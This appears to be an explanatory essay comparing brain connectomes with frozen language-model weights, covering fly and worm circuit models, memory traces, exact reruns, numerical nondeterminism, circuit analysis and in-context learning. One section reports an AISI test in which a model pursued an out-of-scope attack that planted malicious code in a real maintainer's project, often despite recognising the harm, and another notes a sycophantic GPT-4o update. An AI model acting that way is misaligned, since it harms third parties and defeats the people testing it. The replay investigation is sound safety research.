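Some researchers now use wiring to predict what cells do before anyone has recorded from them. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) proposed that six cell types in the fly's visual system detect the orientation of edges. Experimenters can test this by recording from those cells.

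### Same wiring, different activity

For many circuits, nobody knows the task, or knowing it is not enough to predict the circuit's activity. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) studies this problem with pairs of simulated networks. A "teacher" network represents the brain, and a "student" network has the same wiring, but its cells have different biases and gains (how strongly a cell responds to its input). In a talk on the same theory, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran reported that the wiring is often not enough to determine a network's activity, even when the network performs a specific task.

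Suppose two neurons excite each other through connections of strength 1, and each neuron's activity is the same gain g times the other's activity one step earlier. If g is 0.9, activity falls to 12 percent of its starting value after 20 steps. If g is 1.1, it grows to almost seven times that value. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases, so it can't show which will happen. But an investigator who records one neuron will see its activity change by a factor of g² every two steps, either 0.81 or 1.21, and can use this to calculate g and then the other neuron's activity.

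Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found a similar result in large networks. A student trained to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons predicted the others well above chance. The number of recordings it needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, and did not grow with the size of the network. The method failed without the teacher's wiring. Some tests used the wiring of two real fly circuits, but the activity was simulated.

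Experiments on living worms support the same conclusion. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* describes how Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton stimulated the neurons of *C. elegans* one at a time and recorded how the others responded, averaging over 113 genetically identical animals. A model based on the wiring diagram could not reproduce the response patterns. The group later trained a model on part of the recordings, allowing signals to travel only along known connections. This model could predict the remaining responses, including many between neurons with no direct synapse, and it did poorly when the researchers scrambled the wiring. The worm's connectome therefore constrains its activity, but it became useful for prediction only when combined with recordings.

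Scrambled wiring is an important control because some results depend on the connectome much less than they appear to. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) compared a map of 2,825 neurons in a fly larva with 1,000 rewired versions that preserved the number and strength of the neurons' connections. Those two properties largely accounted for the overall size of the network's response. The exact wiring affected where signals went and the patterns of activity in the mushroom body, the part of an insect's brain that stores memories of smells.

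### The simulated fly and the digital sphinx

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and feeding, with its simulated brain displayed alongside. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

Eon's brain model came from work that Philip Shiu, now its head of engineering, and colleagues published in 2024. It contains more than 100,000 simplified neurons, each of which adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over time and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The connection strengths come from the fly connectome and stay fixed. *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the newsletter of the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, credits the model with predicting neural activity and responses involved in feeding and movement.

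The video was much weaker evidence. The Carboncopies Foundation pointed out in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the virtual body already had routines for walking and grooming, and that the brain model only switched them on. A body like that can turn almost any signal into plausible behaviour. Shiu conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

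Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington started work on *The digital sphinx* in December 2025, before Eon's announcement, and posted it as a preprint soon after. They connected a simulated fly body to a network based on the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with no legs. The fly learned to walk after they trained an artificial neural network to translate between the worm's neurons and the fly's body. They trained this network by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful behaviour, and kept the worm network's settings fixed.

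Realistic walking is therefore poor evidence that a simulated brain is correct. The worm's wiring may still have contributed something. One reviewer noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the trained network may have used a rhythm that the worm's circuits produce. Another asked the researchers to repeat the experiment with shuffled wiring and with a random network. Brunton and colleagues expected a random network to work equally well, but had not tested one in the version the reviewers read.

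Comparing a model's individual neurons with recordings, as Lappalainen and colleagues did, is a harder test to pass by accident. Even a model that passed it could not learn a new smell if its connection strengths never changed, as they don't in Eon's fly.

### How a fly stores a memory of a smell

A fly learns smells in its mushroom body, whose wiring researchers know in detail. *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* (Li, Lindsey and colleagues, 2020) describes about 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain. Each Kenyon cell receives input from about six neurons that carry smell signals and fires only when several of them are active together, so any one smell activates a small percentage of the Kenyon cells. Kenyon cells connect to output neurons, some of which promote approach and others avoidance.

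Learning changes these last connections. Dopamine neurons respond to reward or punishment by releasing dopamine into particular compartments of the mushroom body, which has 15. If a Kenyon cell is active when dopamine arrives, its synapses onto the output neurons in that compartment usually become weaker.

In a simplified version of the model in *Minimal circuit motifs for second-order conditioning in the insect mushroom body*, each of 2,000 Kenyon cells connects to two output neurons, one for approach and one for avoidance. Every connection starts with a strength of 1. Smell A activates 100 of the cells, and smell B activates a different 100. At first, each smell sends a signal of 100 to both output neurons, so the fly has no preference. When a reward then arrives with smell A, the active cells' connections to the avoidance neuron weaken to 0.4.

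| Fly and smell | Signal to approach neuron | Signal to avoidance neuron | Tendency to approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, smell A or B | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Rewarded with A, smell A | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Rewarded with A, smell B | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Rewarded with B, smell A | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Rewarded with B, smell B | 100 | 40 | 60 |

A fly that likes A, a fly that likes B and a fly that has learned nothing all have the same 4,000 connections between the same cells, so a map that records only which cells connect will be identical for all three.

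A map that includes the number and size of synapses would help only if learning changed them visibly, and it may not. *A connectome of a learning and memory center* (Takemura, Aso and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments on dopamine receptors which suggest that dopamine acts on the Kenyon cell's side of the synapse, which releases the transmitter. If the memory consists of a lower release probability, the synapse could look the same before and after learning. Takemura and colleagues also mapped one lobe of the mushroom body in a five-day-old male fly and found that only 6 percent of the synapses from Kenyon cells to output neurons received a direct synapse from a dopamine neuron. Dopamine probably reaches many of the others by spreading through the tissue, so the wiring doesn't show which synapses it has affected.

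If better images revealed which synapses had weakened, an investigator could use the connectome to trace the affected Kenyon cells back to their inputs and work out which smells activate them. The compartment containing those synapses would suggest whether the fly had encountered a reward or a punishment. In few other circuits could the content of a memory be inferred so directly from synapses.

The investigator would still have to do this separately for every fly. *Future avenues in Drosophila mushroom body research* notes that in the larva, most Kenyon cells receive random combinations of inputs, so a cell that responds to smell A in one animal may have no exact counterpart in another. Also, in one compartment, a weak synapse may mean only that a smell is familiar. *A neural theory for counting memories* describes an output neuron there that signals whether a smell is new. Each time the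 fly encounters a smell, the active synapses onto this neuron weaken.

### Searching preserved tissue for memories

Researchers have found physical traces of learning in mammals, but they relied on labelling neurons while the animals were alive. In a 2025 *Science* paper, Marco Uytiepo, Anton Maximov and colleagues at Scripps Research used a genetic method to label neurons in the mouse hippocampus that were active while the animals learned an association. They later preserved the tissue and reconstructed parts of it with an electron microscope. More of the labelled neurons' axon endings contacted several spines at once. These neurons did not connect with each other much more than with other cells, although a simple reading of Hebbian learning predicts that they would.

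This is evidence that learning can leave a mark that outlasts the activity that produced it. But the researchers used the label to choose which cells to examine, and the differences they found were between groups of neurons. Knowing that a group of cells took part in learning isn't enough to work out what the mouse learned.

The Carboncopies Foundation and the Brain Preservation Foundation offer a $100,000 prize for the first demonstration of decoding a non-trivial memory, or another learned function, from a static map of synapses alone. In November 2025 they gave $25,000 each to four papers they judged to be leading progress towards this goal, but the Carboncopies Foundation reported that the main prize was still unclaimed. The organisers hope someone will win it within a few years. Experts at the award event had not settled what should count as non-trivial, and the foundations have since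 begun designing example studies to make the target clearer.

### Changed synapses and unmeasured cells

A model built from a connectome may make a wrong prediction because the synapses have changed since the activity being modeled, or because the model uses wrong values for properties missing from the map. Predictions about the two-neuron network above fail only for the second reason, since its connections never change but its activity can't be predicted until someone measures the gain. In the mushroom body, by contrast, someone could know every cell's exact gain and threshold and still not know which smell the fly prefers.

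Recordings from the same animal at different times could help tell these causes apart. Suppose researchers record a mouse's neurons a month before they preserve its brain and again on the last day. If a model built from the map matches neither set of recordings, changes during that month can't be the whole explanation. If it matches only the recordings from the last day, something changed in between, but the synapses, the cells' excitability, or both may have changed.

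Few datasets allow even the simpler half of this test. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that data combining structure and activity from the same individual are exceptionally rare. The best-known example is MICrONS, which recorded neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and then mapped the same cubic millimetre of tissue. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* reports that nearly 12,000 neurons have both kinds of data.

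Researchers can often measure a missing cell property in other animals, because neurons of the same type tend to behave alike. This is why static maps work best for innate circuits such as the fly's motion detectors, which develop in much the same way in every fly. A recording from one fly can fill a gap in the map of another, and the result is still useful for flies that nobody has scanned. But innate wiring doesn't guarantee success. The worm's nervous system is also largely the same from one animal to the next, and its wiring diagram still needed recordings to become predictive.

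For a learned circuit, measurements from other animals can supply the cell properties and the learning rule, but not the synaptic strengths that one animal's experience has produced. A map of the mushroom body can show which smells a fly can tell apart and where it would store a memory of them. Researchers still have to test the fly while it is alive to find out which smells it has learned to seek or avoid.

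## What fixed weights let an investigator do

An investigator who can restart a frozen model from its files can test what caused a particular output. They record the weights, the input and the random choices, and run the model again to check that it gives the same output. Then they change one thing and compare the new output with the original.

The random choices matter because a language model doesn't pick its next token outright. It gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

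p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. The software then draws a random number to choose a token. Suppose deleting a sentence from the prompt raises the probability of "yes" from 0.50 to 0.52, and the software answers "yes" whenever the draw is below that probability. If the draw is 0.51 both times, the answer changes from "no" to "yes", and the deletion must be the cause. With a fresh draw each time, the same change could easily be due to chance.

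A single pair of runs doesn't show how large the effect is. In a long task, the first token that differs affects everything after it, so investigators usually run each version many times and compare how often a given behavior occurs.

### What to save for an exact rerun

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, give a formal definition of repeatability. A system meets it if two requests with the same prompt and the same initial random state always get identical logits, down to the last bit, at every position that both reach. This applies only within one fixed configuration, which includes the weights and everything about the hardware and software that can affect the numbers. In practice, an investigator needs to save:

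- the weights, and the numerical format the software uses for them
- the exact input, including the developer's hidden instructions, the results of any tools and any stored notes the model was given
- the temperature and other sampling settings, and the state of the random number generator
- the version of the software that runs the model, and the type and number of processors
- how the server grouped and divided the work, unless the software guarantees that this makes no difference

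Saving the output also helps, because an investigator can then recover the activations by feeding the full text back through the model, without reproducing the random choices.

### Replaying an incident

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes AISI's effort to find out why. One hypothesis was that the model had treated the project's maintainer as a simulated character in the test.

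In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this with replays. They started from a summary of the model's work up to when it was about to submit the code. Long tasks rely on such summaries because the full record doesn't fit in the model's context. The researchers first corrected words such as "persona", which wrongly described real people as simulated. They then prepared 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, or that the model was on the real internet, and inserted random combinations of 0 to 16 of them.

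From each edited summary, the investigators could either let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator generating the responses of websites and tools, or ask it directly about the maintainer. Each run started from the stored summary, so asking the question could not affect how the model continued the task, whereas a human witness would remember being asked.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits, so a lack of information about the maintainer can't fully explain the behavior. When the researchers added a section that described the accounts as real and out of scope and told the model not to attack them, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere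 from about 3 to 31 percent. Most of the facts in that section were already in the edited summary, so the direct instruction is probably what reduced the attacks.

The same summaries worked for other models. Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, never continued the attack, possibly in part because its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because it so often suspected that its surroundings were simulated.

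These replays differed from the original runs because the model saw a summary instead of the full record and the tools were simulated, though Mythos 5 considered the possibility of simulation in only 9 percent of runs. The edits were also applied in groups, so the results don't show how much any single fact contributed.

### Why the same weights can give different outputs

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1000, because 1004 rounds down to 1000 each time. But 1000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1010, because 1008 rounds up.

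A server usually processes requests from many users together in a batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that batch size can affect how the processor splits up its sums, which changes the order of addition. The processor gives exactly the same result if it multiplies the same two tables of numbers a thousand times, but the batch size varies with how many other people are using the server. The article reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the temperature was zero, which means that the software always picks the top-scoring token. After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size had no effect, all 1,000 answers were the same.

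Such small errors matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while another gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. The two answers used different words at that point, and the rest of each answer built on the word it had used.

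Yuan and colleagues tested four models under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, always choosing the most probable token. They used the numerical formats BF16 and FP16, which store each number in 16 bits, and FP32, which uses 32. In BF16, the accuracy of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations. The length of its answer to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. In FP32, neither varied. On a larger set of maths problems, its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points, probably because gains and losses on individual problems cancel out.

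Switching between number formats can also change the text a model produces. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that repeated runs within either BF16 or FP16 were identical to the last bit under controlled settings. Switching between the two formats changed the text for 49 to 100 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the benchmark. How much this matters depends on what the investigator wants to know. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 26.2 percent of answers to a set of programming problems matched token for token, but 97.6 percent had the same outcome when the researchers ran the code. On a set of maths problems, 19 percent of the model's answers switched between right and wrong.

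A rerun can differ from the original even on the same machine. The model writes its answer one token at a time, but an investigator recomputing the activations usually feeds in the whole text at once, so the software may add numbers in a different order. Qin and colleagues measured how often all the logits matched exactly in this case and when the batch changed. The table shows their results for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and for Vosti, which they built to give repeatable results.

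| Model and software | Matches when the batch changed | Matches when the text went in all at once |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM default | 177 of 296 | 53 of 384 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM batch-invariant mode | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 |
| Gemma 3 4B, vLLM default | 70 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| Gemma 3 4B, vLLM batch-invariant mode | 193 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| Either model, Vosti | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 |

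Qin and colleagues tried two versions of the attention calculation, and the batch-invariant results are for only one of them. Batch-invariant mode worked perfectly for Llama but not for Gemma, so investigators still need to check that a setting meant to ensure repeatability works on the model they are studying.

A mismatch between a rerun and the original run can be as small as one bit, which should rarely change a probe's output. It becomes a problem when it changes a token and the text that follows diverges from the original. An investigator can prevent this by supplying the recorded tokens instead of having the model generate them again.

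Exact repetition is possible even for very large models. *CoRun* (2026) describes Vosti, software that always runs the token-by-token stage with the same batch size and gives each request its own random state. It produced identical outputs on models as large as DeepSeek-V3 and processed text 15 to 324 percent faster than batch-invariant software, but it is still slower than the ordinary modes of competing programs.

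### When the provider replaces the model

None of these precautions help if a developer changes a model's weights but keeps its name. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update made it noticeably more sycophantic (it flattered users and agreed with them too readily), and three days later OpenAI began restoring an earlier version. The model was called GPT-4o throughout. Anyone who saved a conversation from that weekend and repeated it in May was testing different weights. OpenAI could still have examined the withdrawn version if it had kept a checkpoint, but outsiders could not.

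Outsiders have only limited ways to notice such a change. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and offers programmers a "system fingerprint" for tracking changes. An investigator can tell from a new fingerprint that something has changed, but can't use it to restore the old system.

They can also send the same test prompts every week. Batching alters some answers even when the weights stay the same, so one different answer is weak evidence that the weights changed. If an answer appears in 90 of 100 runs one week and only 60 the next, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the hidden instructions may have changed instead of the weights. Researchers who download an open model avoid this problem because their copy changes only if they change it.

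### More contexts than anyone can test

Fixed weights determine a model's logits for every possible context, but nobody can check more than a tiny fraction of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. If a finding holds without exception on n prompts drawn at random from some source, an investigator can be 95 percent confident that exceptions make up less than about 3/n of the prompts from that source, but the test sets no limit for other kinds of prompt. For 200 prompts the limit is 1.5 percent, which would still allow 15,000 exceptions in a million such prompts.

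Understanding a mechanism can help with contexts nobody has tried. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, which made the models' circuits much smaller. One circuit decides whether to end a list with one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and chooses two if the average is high enough.

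Suppose the threshold is 0.15. In a text of 10 tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the circuit chooses correctly. In a text of 40 tokens, two opening brackets give only 0.05, so the circuit wrongly treats them as one. The researchers predicted this kind of failure from the circuit and found it in the full model and in ordinary models of similar ability. But each circuit they interpreted by hand took about a day's work, and they don't expect such models to match the most capable ones because the method is too inefficient.

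Circuits in ordinary models are harder to identify. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the circuits behind six tasks, including addition, simple logic and multiple-choice science questions, in five models and at two levels of detail. The coarser level used whole components: attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, layers of neurons that process each position separately. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 of these components. The finer level used the individual neurons in the MLP blocks, and each model had between 229,376 and 350,208 of them.

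For each of 1,000 examples of a task, an automated method picked out the 10 percent of parts that mattered most to the answer. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that it picked in at least half of the examples. Li and Subramani then measured two things:

- Consistency: the share of the parts picked for a single example that belong to the task's circuit.
- Specificity: how much more accuracy a task loses when researchers disable its own circuit than when they disable another task's.

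They repeated the whole analysis with a second method for picking the parts.

| Measure | Whole components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, first method (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency, second method (median) | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity, first method | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity, second method | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The same components recur from one example of a task to the next, but mostly because they recur in every task. Disabling another task's component circuit does almost as much harm as disabling the task's own. Neuron circuits are much more specific to a task, but they contain only about 4 percent of the neurons that matter in a typical example. In the one model where Li and Subramani tried sparse autoencoder features, the features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

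The two methods also produced different circuits for the same task, with an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical circuits and 0 means no shared parts. The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so the choice of method affected the result more than the choice of task did.

When different place cells are active in a mouse from one week to the next, the brain may have changed. Here, every comparison between tasks and methods used the same model weights, so the differences must come from the examples, the level of detail and the method. To confirm a circuit, another laboratory needs the same examples, level of detail and method, as well as a copy of the model.

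## How a model learns within one context

A frozen model can learn a new task from its prompt. For example, if the prompt lists made-up words and their meanings, the model can then translate those words correctly. This is called in-context learning. It happens entirely in the model's temporary state, and the stored weights don't change.

### Queries, keys and values

Most language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates that vector in a series of layers. Each layer applies its attention heads first, then its MLP block.

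An attention head multiplies each token's vector x by three matrices of fixed weights:

q = W_Q x

k = W_K x

v = W_V x

The results are the token's query, key and value. The head compares the query of token i with the key of every token j up to that point, and uses the scores to take a weighted average of the values:

a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j/√d) / Σ_l exp(q_i·k_l/√d)

output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

Here d is the number of dimensions in each key. The first formula, softmax, also turns logits into probabilities.

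Suppose a query attends to two tokens. Their keys match it with scores of 2 and 0, and their values are 10 and 0. The attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 8.8. If the text had contained a third token with a score of 2 and a value of 4, the output would have been 6.6. The three matrices are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the text.

A token's key and value depend on that token and the text before it, but not on later text, so the software can compute them once and keep them in the key-value cache. It needs each query only once, so it doesn't store queries.

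### How large the cache gets

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on a family of open models, gives the figures needed to work out the size of a real cache. The 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and represents each token with 8,192 numbers, which it divides among 64 attention heads, or 128 each. To save memory, the 64 heads share 8 sets of keys and values. If each number takes 16 bits (2 bytes), every token adds:

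2 (a key and a value) × 80 layers × 8 sets × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

The weights take up 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB, so the cache would outgrow them after about 427,000 tokens. If each of the 64 heads had its own keys and values, this would happen after about 53,000 tokens.

*Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives Llama 3.1 70B's maximum context as 128K tokens. At that length, the cache holds about 43 GB, a little under a third of the size of the weights. A model of the same design with a million-token context would hold 328 GB of temporary state.

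An investigator can save just the text instead of the cache, because running the text through the model again rebuilds the cache, apart from small rounding differences. At 4 bytes per token, 427,000 tokens take up less than 2 MB.

### Context as a temporary change to the weights

A context can also be described as a change to the weights, even though the stored weights stay the same. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Learning without training* for a layer that combines attention with an MLP block. Let A(x) be the attention output for a token x without the context C, and A(C, x) the output with it. The context adds the difference, δA = A(C, x) − A(x). If W is the first weight matrix of the MLP, the MLP begins by computing W A(C, x) with the context and W A(x) without it.

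The theorem gives the smallest change to W that makes the second result equal to the first, measured by the sum of its squared entries:

ΔW = (W δA) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying ΔW by A(x) cancels the denominator and leaves W δA, exactly the missing term. The formula works for any nonzero A(x). ΔW is a rank-one matrix, meaning a single column multiplied by a single row.

For example, let W = [[1, 0], [0, 2]] and A(x) = (1, 0), and suppose the context changes the attention output to (1, 1). Then:

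- δA = (0, 1), and W δA = (0, 2).
- ‖A(x)‖² = 1, so ΔW = [[0, 0], [2, 0]].
- The patched matrix is [[1, 0], [2, 2]], which turns (1, 0) into (1, 2).
- The original matrix turns (1, 1) into (1, 2) as well, so the two results match.

The patch has no effect on a second token, x', with A(x') = (0, 1), because multiplying ΔW by (0, 1) gives (0, 0). If the context also changes the attention output for x' to (1, 1), x' needs a different patch, [[0, 1], [0, 0]].

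Adding the two patches works for both tokens, but not for all others. Suppose the context leaves a third token's attention output unchanged at (1, 1). The combined patch would still alter the MLP's calculation for that token, giving (2, 4) instead of (1, 2). In general, each token needs its own patch.

Real transformers also have a skip connection, which carries the attention output around the MLP. The full theorem therefore includes a second patch, to a bias at the end of the block. Dherin and colleagues checked the result in a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression (fitting a linear rule to example data). When they replaced the context with patches, the output of each block stayed within about a millionth of the original.

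*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the proof to every position in the text and to a more realistic arrangement of layers, but tested it only on linear regression. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) covered the designs of current models such as Gemma, Llama and Falcon, including mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP blocks. Many of these models lack the bias that the original proof relied on, so the second patch has to go elsewhere, which in Gemma is a set of scaling factors.

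Goldwaser and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 1B with prompts such as a request for a Martian weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. At each step, they removed all the earlier text, computed new patches for the next token and compared the patched model's choice with the original model's. With 32-bit numbers, the two models always chose the same token. With BF16, they agreed 87.5 percent of the time, because the calculation sometimes divides by numbers close to zero. A more stable version of the patch raised agreement to 100 percent.

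No patching happens when a model runs normally. To compute a patch, researchers must first run the model with the context and record the attention output. The patches are therefore a second description of the same calculation, and the stored weights and the text fully determine them.

### Is it learning?

Dherin and colleagues also describe the patches as a form of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Gradient descent works out how a loss (a measure of error) would change with each weight, and moves the weights a step in the direction that reduces it:

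W ← W − h∇L(W)

Here h is the step size. The patch changes with each token added to the context, and each change has this form for a suitable loss L.

We can conclude little from this formula alone because any sequence of numbers fits it if L can be different at every step, as Dherin and colleagues acknowledge. Thermometer readings of 10, then 13, then 9 degrees follow gradient descent with h = 1 on the losses −3w and then 4w, but the thermometer isn't learning anything. The formula also holds for an untrained transformer with random weights. It is specific to transformers only in that each step measures how much one more token changes the attention output.

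With certain weights, however, attention does carry out a real step of gradient descent. Suppose a prompt contains pairs of numbers (x_i, y_i) followed by a new number x, and the model has to predict the matching y. Dherin and colleagues use a simplified attention without softmax, and a single row of weights (ω, −1) in place of the MLP. The values are the pairs themselves, the keys are (−ηx_i, 0) and the query is (x, 0), where η is a fixed number. The model's prediction is then:

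ŷ = [ω − η Σ(ωx_i − y_i)x_i]·x

The part in square brackets is the value the slope ω would have after one step of gradient descent with step size η, using half the total squared error on the examples as the loss.

Take ω = 0, η = 0.1, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the new number 3. One step of gradient descent raises the slope from 0 to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the prediction is 3. Attention reaches the same answer without changing any weight:

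- The query matches the two keys with scores of −0.3 and −0.6.
- The attention output is (3, 0) − 0.3 × (1, 2) − 0.6 × (2, 4) = (1.5, −3).
- Multiplying this by the row (0, −1) gives 3.

The correct answer is 6, so a single step gets halfway there. The example proves that fixed weights can implement a learning rule, but not that training gives language models weights like these.

Dherin and colleagues took a transformer trained on linear regression and either put examples in its prompt or fine-tuned its MLP weights on the same examples. The error fell similarly in both cases, and the patches pointed in much the same direction as the fine-tuning updates. This is better evidence than the formula, but it comes from a small model whose only task was regression.

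Results with language are mixed. Dherin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which replacing the labels of the examples in a prompt with random ones hardly reduced accuracy, which suggests that the examples mainly help a model recognise a task it already knows. Later work found that larger models start to follow swapped labels, so the examples seem to give them new information. Goldwaser and colleagues caution that the existence of a patch doesn't imply that a transformer runs the corresponding learning algorithm.

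### One patch for a whole prompt

If a context acted like a single change to the weights, an investigator could save that change instead of the text. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) tested how closely one fixed change to the weights, or patch, can reproduce a context's effect. They ran Gemma 3 1B on examples with and without an instruction, measured what the instruction added to the attention output in each layer, and computed the patch that best fitted all the examples. Part of the patch is the average of these differences across examples. Averaging such differences is also a common way to make a steering vector.

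| Task | Accuracy with the prompt | Accuracy with one fixed patch instead |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Made-up dictionary of 32 entries | 100% | 91% |

The patch preserved simple instructions well but lost much of the model's accuracy on capitals. On the made-up dictionaries, accuracy also fell sharply when the questions were formatted differently from the examples used to compute the patch. So a fixed patch can replace some prompts, but an investigator who wants to know what the model would have done should keep the prompt text. A patch saved into the model would become an ordinary change to the stored weights.

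### Layers that rewrite weights as they read

Some models contain matrices that the software really does rewrite with each token. These matrices are fast weights. The simplest kind comes from linear attention, which leaves out the exponential in softmax. Without it, the layer can add each new value and key to a running total, S, and doesn't need to keep the individual tokens:

S ← S + v kᵀ

output = S q

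The matrix S stays the same size however long the text becomes. If keys and values have 128 dimensions each, S holds 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens combined. But everything in the text has to share that space, and entries with similar keys interfere with each other.

Another rule first checks what the memory currently returns for the key, and then corrects the error:

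S ← S − β(S k − v) kᵀ

S k is the memory's current output, v is the correct one, and β sets how much of the error to remove. This update is the delta rule, which Schlag and colleagues applied to fast weights in 2021. The table compares the two rules for one-dimensional vectors, with S starting at 0 and β = 0.5.

| Input | S with adding | S with correcting |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1, v = 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The same again | 4 | 1.5 |
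| The same again | 6 | 1.75 |
| k = 1, v = 0 | 6 | 0.875 |

If each update adds to what is stored, repetition keeps pushing the answer further past 2, and the final input can't replace the old value with 0. If each update corrects what is stored, the answer approaches 2 with repetition, then moves towards 0 after the final input.

*FG²-GDN* (2026) describes each such correction as one step of gradient descent. The description is literal here, because the processor calculates an error and changes S to reduce it. The loss is half the squared error, ½‖S k − v‖², and β is the step size.

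Many recent models also let old entries fade. *OSDN* (2026) gives the rule for a widely used design called Gated DeltaNet:

S ← αS(I − βk kᵀ) + βv kᵀ

I is the identity matrix, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer recomputes for each token. If α stayed at 0.99, an entry that nothing else changed would lose half its strength in about 69 tokens.

A copy of S shows what the memory would return now, but often not how S reached that state. In the one-dimensional example, setting β to 1 makes each new value completely replace the old one. Similarly, a synapse at its maximum strength no longer shows how often it has been used. To recover earlier versions of S, an investigator has to run the text through the model again.

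### Networks that train during use

S can only store linear relationships between keys and values. Test-time-training layers replace it with a small neural network, f, whose weights the software trains while the model reads. For each token or group of tokens, the software adjusts f by gradient descent to bring f(k) closer to v, then feeds the query into the updated network to get the layer's output, f(q). Ordinary training sets the starting weights of f, and the software returns to them for each new text.

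*Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) reports several results that don't fit the obvious interpretation that f memorises the text and the query looks something up in it. In one test, running more steps of gradient descent at each update made f(k) match v more closely but made the model worse at its task. This result doesn't rule out memorisation, because the rest of the model had learned to work with the original number of steps.

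In the second test, Liu and colleagues avoided that problem by retraining models from scratch with gradient ascent, which moves f(k) away from v instead of towards it. In a third test, they computed the output using the key instead of the query. They ran both tests on a language model, a model that generates new views of a scene, and an image classifier.

| Version | Text: perplexity (lower is better) | New views: image quality in decibels (higher is better) | Images: accuracy |
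|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Key in place of query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. Neither change made much difference to any of the models.

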